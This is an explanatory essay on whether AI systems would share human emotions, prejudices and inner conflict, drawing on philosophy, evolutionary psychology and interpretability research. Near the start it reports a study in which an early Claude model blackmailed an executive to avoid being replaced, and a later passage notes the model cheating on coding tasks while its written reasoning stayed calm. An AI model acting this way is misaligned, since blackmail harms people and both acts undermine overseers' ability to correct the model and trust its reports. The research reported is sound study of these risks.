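# Whether AI would share human emotions, prejudices and inner conflict

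## What the question asks

People have emotions, hold prejudices, want things that conflict and sometimes deceive themselves. The question of whether an artificial mind would share these traits belongs partly to the philosophy of mind and partly to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm. For a long time the question concerned imaginary machines, but it now also concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whose internal workings researchers can examine.

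The answer matters most for predicting how an AI system will act in situations nobody has tested, because such predictions depend on some picture of what kind of thing the system is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes three common pictures: a rigid program that matches patterns, an alien with goals that people cannot read, and something like a digital human. Pressure seems to affect how a system behaves, which an engineer who holds the first picture would have little reason to investigate. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant whose employer was about to replace it, and let it discover that the executive in charge was having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model resorted to blackmail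 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the internal activity associated with the concept "desperate", and fell when they strengthened "calm". The released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail.

Prediction can also go wrong through anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, part of the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, pairs this error with "mechanomorphism", the assumption that a thing with mechanical parts must be cold, inflexible and unimaginative.

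### Four kinds of inner conflict

"Inner conflict" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

A mind has *inconsistent beliefs* when the things it believes cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) points out that a person can believe a claim and also believe its negation without ever believing the two together. The person may have formed the beliefs years apart and never compared them.

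A mind has a *motive conflict* when two or more of its goals or drives favour different actions at the same time. This can happen even if all the beliefs involved are true.

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort a person feels when they hold inconsistent beliefs or act against a belief. Inconsistency alone is not enough to cause it, because something in the mind has to notice the conflict and push the person to resolve it. They may change their behaviour or a belief, but often they just add beliefs that make the behaviour look reasonable.

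*Self-deception* is holding a false or slanted belief because it serves some interest, even though the same mind has access to information against it. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman who has seen the signs that her firm will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. She has the relevant information, and a motive explains her mistake.

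Philosophers disagree about how much more self-deception requires. In the traditional model, a person lies to herself by intentionally getting herself to believe the opposite of what she knows is true. This is puzzling because it is hard to see how anyone could fall for a trick while playing it. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that neither the intention nor the contradictory beliefs are necessary. On his account it is enough, roughly, that a motive biases how someone treats the evidence, that she forms a false belief as a result, and that her evidence favours the opposite, which she still thinks may well be true. An AI system would need a plan to fool itself under the traditional model, but under Mele's account it would need only a motive that biased how it treated evidence.

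A smoker who knows the risks can have any one of the four without the others, or none of them. *Neural Responses to Smoking Stimuli Are Influenced by Smokers' Attitudes* (Stippekohl, Winkler and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes "consonant" smokers, who like smoking and would not quit even if quitting were easy, from "dissonant" smokers, who would like to stop. A consonant smoker who knows the mortality figures and judges the pleasure worth the risk is not in conflict, even if others think him unwise.

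Most smokers are not like him. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Adult Smoking Cessation* reports that in the United States in 2022, 67.7% of adult smokers wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. A woman in her first week without cigarettes who craves one and refuses it has only a motive conflict, because her beliefs agree with one another, she is acting on her own judgement, and she is under no illusion.

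Her judgement need not weaken the craving, either. Stippekohl and colleagues studied 16 smokers who were content with their smoking and 16 who were not. They recorded the smokers' brain activity while showing them pictures of someone taking a first puff. The discontented smokers had stronger responses in the amygdala, hippocampus and insula, regions that play a part in addiction, although the two groups rated the pictures alike. The researchers had expected the opposite. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result fits the idea that wanting to stop and wanting to smoke depend on partly separate systems.

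If the woman gives in, lights the cigarette and feels bad because she believes she should not have, she has dissonance as well as a motive conflict. Dissonance can also occur without a motive conflict. A former smoker whose cravings ended years ago may feel uneasy that he smoked around his children while believing it was wrong.

A smoker can also relieve the discomfort by changing what he believes about smoking. *Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India* separates "functional" beliefs, such as that cigarettes help concentration, from "risk-minimizing" beliefs, which play down the danger. In *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* (1991), a survey of 186 people, smokers knew as many facts about the effects of smoking as non-smokers and ex-smokers did, yet they rated their own risk of lung cancer below that of the average smoker. Any one of them might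 have been right, since some people smoke less than others, so the survey cannot show which smokers were deceiving themselves. But a smoker who knows the facts and misjudges his own risk because he would rather not be afraid is self-deceived, and if the self-deception succeeds, he feels no discomfort.

Plain inconsistency needs no such motive. A smoker may have read that low-tar brands are no safer than others, yet remember an old advertisement and recommend a low-tar brand to her brother as the healthier choice. She has nothing to gain or lose by it, and she has never compared the two beliefs.

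Language models readily show this plain kind. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model reached the right answer in its preliminary reasoning, began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, and then called it correct in the next line. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Finding out whether a model is under any pressure to make such answers consistent would take a further experiment, of a kind psychologists have long run on people.

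### Feeling and function

"Emotion" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a feeling or a state that affects attention and behaviour. Fear is felt, but it also directs attention to the threat and makes flight or caution more likely. In people the feeling and the effects normally occur together, but they might not in a machine. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that shapes behaviour as an emotion would in a person, whether or not the system feels anything.

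In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), the study behind the blackmail result, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" in much this sense for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They stress that these emotions may work quite differently from human ones and do not imply any subjective experience.

Emotional language is a third, separate thing. A chatbot may apologise out of verbal habit, with no underlying state that affects anything else it does. A state can also affect behaviour without showing in the language. In Anthropic's experiments, stronger "desperate" activity sometimes led the model to cheat on programming tasks while its written reasoning stayed calm.

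The chapters that follow are about functional emotion, which researchers can study experimentally by looking for the state, altering it and seeing whether behaviour changes. Whether any machine is conscious remains an open question, and the argument does not depend on the answer.

### Prejudice and honest error

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport defined ethnic prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". *The Origins of Prejudice*, by Anderson, Coures and colleagues, starts from this definition. The word "inflexible" distinguishes prejudice from ordinary error. Allport thought that people who make an ordinary error correct it when new evidence comes in, while prejudiced people resist the evidence and tend to grow emotional when their prejudice is threatened.

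Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, discusses a case from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. The men around him agree, he has never met a woman who pursued it, and the local library's books on abstract subjects are all by men. His belief is false, but it is an honest mistake. Then he goes to university and studies alongside women who are plainly good at abstract thought. If he still holds the belief after that, it is a prejudice.

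The philosopher Endre Begby rejects this account. He defines a prejudice as a negatively charged stereotype about a group, however a person acquired it, so in his view Solomon is prejudiced from the start. Solomon may even be reasonable to keep the belief for a while, because stereotypes are seldom claims about every member of a group. Finding ducks that don't lay eggs, for example, doesn't disprove "Ducks lay eggs." Vinten defends the older view.

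A language model that has absorbed a stereotype from skewed text is in a similar position to Solomon before university, and it already meets Begby's definition. Testing whether it meets Allport's requires giving it contrary evidence and seeing whether its judgements shift, so a finding that a model reproduces a stereotype is not enough to show prejudice in his sense. Stanley Gaines and Edward Reed objected in 1995 that Allport's approach underplays the self-serving reasons people have for their prejudices. A machine might have the faulty generalisation without any such reason to keep it.

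### How developers build a language model

A language model is a network of simple computing units whose output depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set those values in two main stages.

In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of mostly human text. After each attempt, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers don't program in the rules of arithmetic or how people behave, but good prediction depends on both. A model needs a method of multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and some grasp of the characters to continue a story. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story that the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware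 that he is after the same job, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To predict David's behaviour from his situation, the model has to represent what he wants, what Linda does not know, and the conflict between his friendship and his ambition. Models therefore learn about people's conflicting motives before developers have given the models any settled character.

Researchers call the product of this stage a base model. It continues documents of any kind. To turn it into an assistant, developers have it continue one kind of document, a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", writing the Assistant's part. In *post-training*, they then adjust the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely, and to help the model succeed at tasks such as programming.

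Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines a character that the base model could already portray. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. Even someone who doubts that the model has goals and beliefs can sensibly talk about the character's. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is. One rival view is that the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has purposes of its own. An opposite view likens the model to an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. A third possibility, between these two, is that training produces a crude "router" that switches between characters according to, say, which of them keeps the user engaged. If either the shoggoth or the router view is right, something that is not human-like at all could control a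 very human character.

A language model converts text into numbers, and each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford University, describes these intermediate numbers, or *activations*, as what the model uses to compute its output text. Activations change with every word, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. They are the closest thing a model has to brain activity, but they are easier to study because researchers can record all of them and change them at will.

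A concept often corresponds to a direction in this activity, meaning a pattern of higher and lower values across many numbers. To find the direction for "desperate", Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories about desperate characters, averaged the activations that the stories produced, and subtracted the average across all the emotions they studied. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result is an *emotion vector*. Researchers can estimate when the concept is active by measuring how closely the model's current activations line up with the vector. They can test what the concept causes by adding or subtracting the vector while the model runs, which is called *steering*. Steering produced the changes in the blackmail rate.

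### How a human trait could reach a machine

Humans have emotions and conflicting drives because of evolution. A machine did not evolve that way, so any human traits it has must come from another source.

The most direct way to give an AI human emotions, prejudices and inner conflict would be to copy a human brain in software. A detailed enough copy would inherit its owner's whole psychology, including the traits nobody would have chosen.

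Developers can also give a model a trait deliberately. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* uses the term "character training" for post-training that aims to build traits, values and manner into a model. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically.

A model can also pick up the trait from human text, because it learned to predict people who had it. Anthropic thinks this explains a great deal. It says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. Traits acquired this way can be useless. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

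Finally, a machine can arrive at a trait without any human example, because the trait is useful. If Anyone Builds It argues that the best way to predict a strong chess program is to ask which move is most likely to win, and that an AI system pursuing goals in the world will act as if it wants things because acting that way helps it succeed. Marks and colleagues point to networks that began with random parameters and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Mental shortcuts might arise in the same way. Vinten notes in his discussion of Begby that people rely on rules of thumb because their memory and capacity are limited, and machines might develop them because they have limits too.

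A trait that a machine has because it is useful should fade where it stops helping, but a trait it picked up from human text may appear even where it does harm.

### The main positions

Much of the disagreement is about which route will dominate. If Anyone Builds It argues that AIs will probably not have human-like emotions, however much they act as if they want things. Marks and colleagues hold that today's assistants are best understood as human-like characters, and that reasoning about them in psychological terms is productive. Others regard the assistants' human-like behaviour as shallow imitation with no real emotion behind it. Some theorists argue that any agent with several needs and little time to choose between them requires something that functions as emotion, whatever its origin. There is also disagreement about whether a mind with a single purpose would be free of inner conflict,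 or whether conflict would still arise among the parts and subgoals it would have to rely on.

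## How evolution gave people conflicting motives

Natural selection spreads inherited traits that lead to more copies of themselves. Although this one standard shaped the whole human mind, people do not have a single goal that all their other desires serve, such as leaving as many descendants as possible. They use contraception, adopt other people's children and risk their lives for sport. They have many motives, which often conflict for several separate reasons. Some of these reasons apply only to creatures with genes and families, while others could arise in a mind with a very different history.

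### Many adaptations and no master goal

An *adaptation* is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped its bearers, or their relatives, to reproduce. *Fitness* is, roughly, this reproductive success. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that people carry out adaptations rather than calculate fitness. When Susan salts her eggs, it makes sense to ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how that liking suited her distant ancestors' need for salt and their chances of finding it. It is a mistake to ask how she is increasing her fitness.

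Some of these mechanisms do pursue immediate goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides doubt that any computational system could have "maximise your fitness" as a goal. Someone choosing between two meals can taste salt and feel hunger, but cannot observe which meal will lead to more grandchildren.

An adaptation can therefore keep operating in surroundings where it no longer helps. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, give the example of incest avoidance. Children who spend their first years in close contact tend to have little sexual interest in each other as adults. This was useful for most of human history, because children who grew up together were usually relatives. But Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups, and these children also grew up with little sexual interest in one another, although they would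 have made suitable partners. A mind that calculated fitness would have taken into account that they were not siblings. *Adaptation Executors*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Grognor, applies the same idea to taste buds, which keep favouring calories in people who are short of other nutrients.

Not all evolutionary researchers accept this. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from applying a single deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. They reply that behaviour matches fitness only as far as the present happens to resemble the past. The kibbutz case supports them, since Dunbar's rule would not have produced it.

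If the mind is a collection of mechanisms, each with its own trigger, then one situation can trigger two that favour different actions. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, recalls being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada. The sight of the drop made him terrified of falling, but he also needed to keep moving to reach safety. Both responses protect a climber's life and neither depends on a false belief, so in the previous chapter's terms he had only a motive conflict.

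Selection also limits such conflicts. An animal that could not decide between fleeing and feeding would do neither well, and Tooby and Cosmides include choosing between motives among the problems that ancestral minds had to solve for tens of millions of years. But evolution cannot start again from scratch. Tooby and Cosmides compare an evolving species to a ship that never enters dry dock, so its crew must replace it plank by plank while keeping it afloat. Tooby adds that it is hard to engineer consistent rules for which mechanism should override which. People can settle conflicts between their motives, but only imperfectly.

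### Genes with different interests

Traits in one body usually spread or fail together, so they evolve to cooperate. But Tooby and Cosmides note that in a sexual species, different sets of genes reach the next generation by different routes, and the behaviour that best spreads one set may not be best for another. Biologists call this a conflict of interest, though a gene has an "interest" in an outcome only in the sense that the outcome would leave more copies of it.

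The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers described conflicts of this kind within families. A mother is related to each of her children by 1/2, while each child is related to itself by 1 and to a full sibling by only 1/2. Suppose the last helping of food is worth 3 units of fitness to a girl and 4 to her brother. The mother's genes spread best if the boy eats it, but the girl's spread best if she eats it herself, because 3 × 1 is more than 4 × 1/2. Giving it to the boy is best for both the mother's and the girl's genes only if he would gain more than 6 units.

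Trivers (2000), in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, suggests how this conflict between parent and child could become a conflict within the child. A child benefits from having an inner version of its parents' voice because parents and children mostly have the same interests. But selection also favours parents who press their children to be less selfish towards relatives than suits the children's own genes. The inner voice may therefore give too much weight to the parents' interests, so the child has to discount it.

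Trivers illustrates this with a case that Dori LeCroy described, a patient of about thirty whose alcoholic mother had abused her as a child. She remembered the abuse and talked about it, but she showed no anger, thought badly of herself and insisted that her mother was a beautiful person. LeCroy suggests that identifying with her mother had helped her get some care. The case fits the theory but doesn't test it, because a frightened child could learn to placate her mother regardless of their genetic interests.

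Plants provide firmer evidence that genes in one body can work against each other. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have their own DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring. Many flowering plants have both male and female parts and can fertilise themselves. For genes in the cell nucleus, self-fertilisation raises the plant's relatedness to its offspring from 1/2 to 1. Mitochondrial DNA gains nothing, because every seed gets it anyway, and it loses if inbred offspring are weaker. Trivers reports that in species that can fertilise themselves, mitochondrial DNA can make the pollen sterile, and nuclear genes often make it fertile again.

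Trivers expects the more important conflict in people to be between genes from the mother and genes from the father. Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, but a small number are *imprinted*, meaning they are active only when inherited from the mother, or only when inherited from the father. The evolutionary biologist David Haig explained imprinting as the result of a conflict over how to treat relatives.

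If a boy's mother has another child by an unrelated man, a gene the boy got from her has a 1/2 chance of having a copy in this half-sibling, and a gene from his father has no chance. Suppose a helping of food is worth 3 units to the boy and 8 to the half-sibling. The boy's maternal genes do better if he gives it up, since 8 × 1/2 is 4, which is more than 3. His paternal genes do better if he eats it, since the half-sibling has no copies of them. Unlike an ordinary gene, an imprinted gene can respond to this difference, because how it acts depends on which parent it came from.

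Whether any of this affects the mind is uncertain. Trivers cites experiments on mice that were mixtures of normal cells and cells with a double dose of one parent's genes. Cells with only maternal genes did well in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, but did not survive in the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and other basic drives. Cells with only paternal genes did the reverse. Trivers imagines the neocortex pushing the animal to invest in family and the hypothalamus pushing it to satisfy its own hunger. The experiments are about where cells survive, though, so they are weak evidence about why a person hesitates between duty and appetite.

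Inner conflict could also arise without any conflict between genes. Everyone has some harmful traits, from mutation or faulty development. Trivers suggests that selection may have produced a mechanism that detects and suppresses them. Even the defective gene would benefit, since its survival depends on the body's success. The person might still experience the suppression as a struggle with themselves.

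### Beliefs that never meet

Separate mechanisms can also explain how a person comes to hold incompatible beliefs. The psychologist Robert Kurzban argues that the mind consists of many specialised systems, or *modules*, and that information in one need not be available to another. Two modules can therefore hold contradictory information, just as two departments of a company can keep different figures. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), Kurzban teases philosophers for worrying about contradictions within the mind, which he thinks they do only because they assume the mind is a single thing. In *Two problems with "self-deception"* (2011), he accepts that being wrong can be strategically useful, but says there may be no "self" to deceive.

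Vision is the clearest case of a sealed-off system. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepts that much of perception works like this. But in his review of Kurzban's book for the *London Review of Books*, he criticises the step from there to "massive" modularity, the thesis that such systems do nearly all our thinking. He describes them as little people in the head who don't much talk to one another. Someone deciding whether to visit a sick friend may weigh the weather, the train fare, the risk of infection and the friend's feelings together, which sealed systems could not do by themselves. Tooby thinks of the mind as a bundle of specialised programs, but accepts that it needs common formats and translation between them.

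People can hold incompatible beliefs even if their minds are much less divided than massive modularity implies. The Edge essay *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions* gives two examples from the brain. A frightening event such as a robbery leaves one memory through the hippocampus and another through the amygdala, and the second is harder to erase. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected can draw a circle with one hand and a triangle with the other at the same time. The essay describes the brain as a machine built of conflicting parts, which compete to control behavior when a dieter sees a cake. A car, by contrast, has only one driver deciding where to turn.

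### Choices that reverse with time

Someone can be in conflict even over a single kind of reward, because the same choice looks different from different points in time. The psychiatrist George Ainslie made this the centre of his account of weak will. People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Ainslie argued that people's discounting follows a hyperbola, a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A simple version is

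V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of the reward, A is its size, D is the delay and k is a number that says how impatient the person is.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone chooses between 50 now and 100 in three days. The 50 is worth 50 / (1 + 0) = 50, and the 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 3) = 25, so they take the 50. If both rewards are ten days further away, the 50 is worth 50 / 11, or about 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100 / 14, or about 7.1, so they plan to wait for the 100. They keep that preference until the smaller reward is two days away, when both are worth about 16.7. After that, they prefer the 50.

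Economists' standard model is exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. For someone whose rewards lose 30% a day, the 100 in three days is worth 34.3 (100 × 0.7³), so they too take the 50. Adding ten days to both delays multiplies both values by 0.7¹⁰, so they still prefer the 50.

| Days added to both delays | 50, hyperbolic | 100 three days later, hyperbolic | 50, exponential | 100 three days later, exponential |
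|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The same holds for any fixed daily rate of loss. Someone who discounts at only 10% a day values the 100 at 72.9 and waits for it, as they would have planned to. An exponential discounter can be patient or impatient, but the passing of time alone never changes their choice. It can change a hyperbolic discounter's choice, because an extra day lowers a reward's value much more at short delays than at long ones. Going from no delay to one day halves the value, while going from ten days to eleven lowers it by about 8%.

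A smoker's preferences can change without her learning anything new about smoking. On Sunday evening she sincerely prefers health to Monday's cigarettes, but on Monday morning, with the packet in reach, she prefers the cigarette. If she can foresee the change, she has a reason to act against her later self, for example by throwing the packet away on Sunday. Ainslie treated the preferences that win at different times as rival interests that bargain with one another, which makes a person something like a group.

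It is less clear why selection would have left people with such a curve. Steep discounting makes sense for an animal that might lose delayed food to a rival or die before eating it. But an exponential curve can be steep without producing reversals, so the explanation also has to account for the curve's shape.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Self-deception is harder to explain than a motive conflict, because false beliefs usually harm the people who hold them. Trivers gives the crash of Air Florida Flight 90 as an example. During take-off, while they could still stop, the co-pilot repeatedly pointed out that the instrument readings did not agree. The pilot spoke only once, to explain the readings away. Trivers thinks the same casual confidence may have served the pilot well in many minor situations.

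Robert Trivers first published his theory of why self-deception evolved in 1976, in a sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals often gain by deceiving one another, so selection favours animals that can spot deceit. One way to spot it is by signs that the deceiver knows the truth, such as a strained voice or sweating palms. Selection then favours deceivers who do not consciously know the truth, because they show no such signs.

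In the version Trivers published in 2000, the mind stores both the true and the false information. It keeps the true version in the unconscious and the false one in the conscious mind, which other people see first. He offers himself as an example. For at least forty years he had been stealing pens, matches and chalk without noticing, and he once took a school principal's keys off the desk between them. He found out only because his pockets filled up. If anyone had accused him, he would have been genuinely surprised. The habit did not always benefit him, since he also pocketed his own chalk while lecturing and then had none to write with.

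von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed the theory with two further advantages. Lying is hard mental work, and someone who believes the false story is spared it. And if others discover the falsehood, they may punish an honest mistake less than a lie. They also extended the theory beyond particular lies to people's general opinion of themselves. Someone who sincerely overrates their own ability shows more confidence than they should, and confidence brings social rewards. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they point to divisions for which psychologists already had evidence, such as those between conscious and unconscious memories and between automatic and controlled processes.

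People overrate themselves. Trivers cites surveys in which 80% of American high-school seniors thought they had better than average leadership ability and 94% of professors put themselves in the top half of their profession. But people define "leadership" differently, and such surveys cannot show whether overrating oneself serves to persuade others.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested that directly. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich had ten minutes to solve 15 puzzles from an intelligence test, in anonymous groups of four. The researchers then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. The other half didn't know about the interviews. Next, everyone privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of their group. To reward honest estimates,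 the researchers had participants choose between winning a prize if they were in the top two and winning the same prize at various known odds. Anyone who exaggerated risked turning down a better bet.

The contestants' average estimate was 62.0%, and the others' was 57.8%. Two people in each group of four are in the top two, so the average should have been 50%, and both halves were overconfident. The prospect of persuading someone added about four percentage points. That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and lost it when the researchers left out one person from the control group, who had given an estimate of 5%. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006), which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

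The experiment also tested whether confidence persuades, which required changing people's confidence without changing their ability. A computer showed each contestant a coloured ball. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball and otherwise saw a red one, and the odds were reversed for everyone else. Some contestants therefore got misleading good or bad news by chance. The control group then interviewed the contestants face to face. Each contestant said one sentence, giving the probability that they were in the top two, and the interviewer had a few more seconds to look at them.

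Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points after controlling for the number the contestant stated, which suggests that contestants persuaded interviewers through their manner as well as their words. In a third of the sessions, the interviewers first had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. These interviewers seemed to ignore confidence and identify the real top scorers, which would be evidence against the theory in cases where audiences are alert. But too few contestants in those sessions got misleading feedback to draw a conclusion.

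Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern and identified one way the belief becomes inflated. Participants whose goal was to persuade their peers overestimated their performance more than those whose goal was to be accurate. When allowed to gather information about how they had done, those trying to persuade searched in ways more likely to bring good news. The added confidence again made them more persuasive.

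### Whether the audience matters

These experiments show that a motive can bias a belief, which is the core of self-deception on Alfred Mele's account. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) sets a stricter test in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*. He argues that a mind deceives itself only if it has two representations of the same thing, one accurate and one slanted, and the part with the accurate one controls what information reaches the other part. A thermostat that reads too high is not deceiving itself, because it has no second, accurate reading. By this test, the Munich contestants may only have been biased, since the experiment does not show that they also had an accurate estimate.

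An older experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim comes closer. They played people recordings of voices and asked which were their own, while measuring the electrical response of their skin. This response is stronger to one's own voice than to a stranger's. Some people failed to recognise their own voice and others claimed a stranger's, but their skin response was usually correct. According to Trivers, who relies heavily on this study, people began to deny their own voices after the researchers made them feel bad about themselves, and began to claim other people's after the researchers made them feel good. So the body registered the correct information, and the mistakes were motivated. It is debatable whether a skin response amounts to a belief.

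Trivers's argument about self-deception requires audiences who are good at detecting lies, because otherwise ordinary lying would work well enough. But according to Vrij (2011), the research shows that people are poor at it. Schwardmann and van der Weele acknowledge that people in laboratories do only slightly better than chance, but think this may understate the abilities of spouses and professional recruiters. Trivers similarly says in *Scientific American*'s *Lies We Tell Ourselves* that cues to lying are hard to read in a stranger, because there is no known behaviour to compare them with. If so, self-deception should be most useful among people who know each other well, and interviews lasting a few seconds are a poor test of it.

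Other researchers think self-deception can be useful even when it doesn't help people deceive others. Overconfidence, for example, is usually explained by the comfort it brings, since thinking well of oneself is pleasant and eases worry about the future. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that such processes benefit the individual enough to have evolved for that reason alone. Trivers himself allows for something like this. He notes that people weigh their options fairly while deciding, then persuade themselves that they chose the best one, which may help them carry out the decision.

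Pinker doubts that false beliefs are a good way to motivate anyone. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying, but a person acts only when the chance seems to be above 50%. Evolution could make him believe that the chance is 70%, or it could make him willing to act at 30%. Both get him to act, but the second is better because it keeps his belief accurate, and other decisions may depend on that belief. Similarly, someone who always dresses too warmly should change his rule about when to wear a sweater. If he rigs his thermometer to read five degrees high, he will leave his potted plants out on a freezing night. The argument is different when a person has an audience, because other people respond to the belief he displays and would not be impressed by a private change in his rule for acting.

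This is a strong argument about good design, but evolution does not always find the best design, as the comparison with the ship at sea suggests. Pinker answers that without a standard of good design, people could make up an evolutionary story for any quirk of the mind after the fact. Both sides seem to have something to explain in the Munich figures. Both groups had the same reasons to think well of themselves, so comfort cannot easily explain the gap between them. But the control group was also overconfident, by nearly eight points in the first experiment, although its members did not expect to persuade anyone. Trivers could reply that people evolved with a constant audience and stay overconfident out of habit when they are alone. That reply fits his theory but makes it harder to test.

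McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest in *Protesting too much* (2011) that the audience for self-deception may be oneself. On their "self-signalling" account, people say or do things partly to give themselves evidence of what they are like. This would explain why some self-deceivers repeat their claims like a ritual, and why what they say often differs from what they seem to believe.

In the remaining accounts, self-deception has no purpose. Mercier (2011), in *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?*, points out that biased beliefs can make a person's messages less convincing, and that a lie can end up doing worse damage to a relationship. He attributes the biases to people's general tendency to think well of themselves, their habit of looking for reasons to support what they already believe, and their lack of access to their own unconscious minds. Huang and Bargh (2011) trace self-deception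 to separate goals that guided behaviour before minds had any central self. They argue that such goals can still direct behaviour towards their own ends in ways that mislead the person who has them.

The accounts also differ over which minds would deceive themselves. In Trivers's theory, self-deception is useful only where others watch for lies and liars give themselves away. In Huang and Bargh's theory, self-deception requires only goals that operate independently, which a mind could have without having evolved.

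## The argument that a built mind would lack human motives

If people owe their motives to natural selection, then a mind that engineers build might have none of them. Writers on AI have often used this argument against stories in which robots resent their makers and rise up. It has four steps:

1. Human motives such as anger, pride and the desire for status are complex adaptations, with many parts that have to work together.
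2. Complex adaptations arise only where selection favours them over many generations.
3. A mind that engineers build has no such history.
4. It will therefore lack these motives unless somebody puts them in.

The conclusion contains an exception, and much of the later dispute is about how easily motives can get in unintentionally. The argument also covers only traits that are complicated in the way an eye is. It does not rule out a simple tendency that arises by accident, or a strategy that a clever mind works out for itself.

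### The AI that does not punch back

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is the fullest early statement of this argument. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if someone punched an AI in the nose. In a person, adrenaline surges and the hands form fists before any conscious thought. A young AI would notice that something unexpected and bad had happened and start thinking about it.

An AI's conclusions about being punched would depend on how much it knew. An AI with no understanding of people would treat the fist like a falling branch and decide to stand somewhere else next time. With a little more understanding, it would realise that the attacker had aimed at it and that the next punch would follow it if it moved. It could then block the punch, talk the attacker out of throwing another, or find out what the attacker really wanted. Yudkowsky imagines it asking whether the punch was necessary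 and whether the attacker could stop wanting such things.

Hitting back would be a strange idea to such a mind. Its only direct effect is to hurt a human, which the AI has no reason to want. It helps only because people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, so to come up with it on its own, the AI would need to understand that attackers consider retaliation before they act. People never had to work this out, because their ancestors who hit back did better than those who didn't and passed on the reflex.

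An AI might not take an attack personally. Suppose it controls a city's traffic and needs 512 GB of memory to predict congestion, and someone who hates it pulls out 1 GB. It would register the shortage as an obstacle to predicting congestion. It would need the idea of a self with enemies to see that the person was attacking it rather than the memory or the traffic system. Yudkowsky thinks that people are born with that idea and that an AI would have to learn it.

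Yudkowsky accepts that a clever AI might learn that retaliation is useful, but says that choosing to retaliate as a means to something else is different from having an urge to do it. He thinks the AI would not give itself this urge for the sake of a faster response, because its hardware differs from a brain's. Neurons work at about 200 steps a second, so a brain has to have its responses ready in advance. A processor that runs at two billion steps a second could work out each time whether retaliating would help. A reflex would make it perhaps 0.01% to 1% faster, but the AI would sometimes retaliate when doing so damaged its own goals.

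This part of the argument assumes a mind that derives each action from its goals by explicit reasoning. Language models don't fit that description well, because much of what they do is closer to a prepared response that training has built into their parameters.

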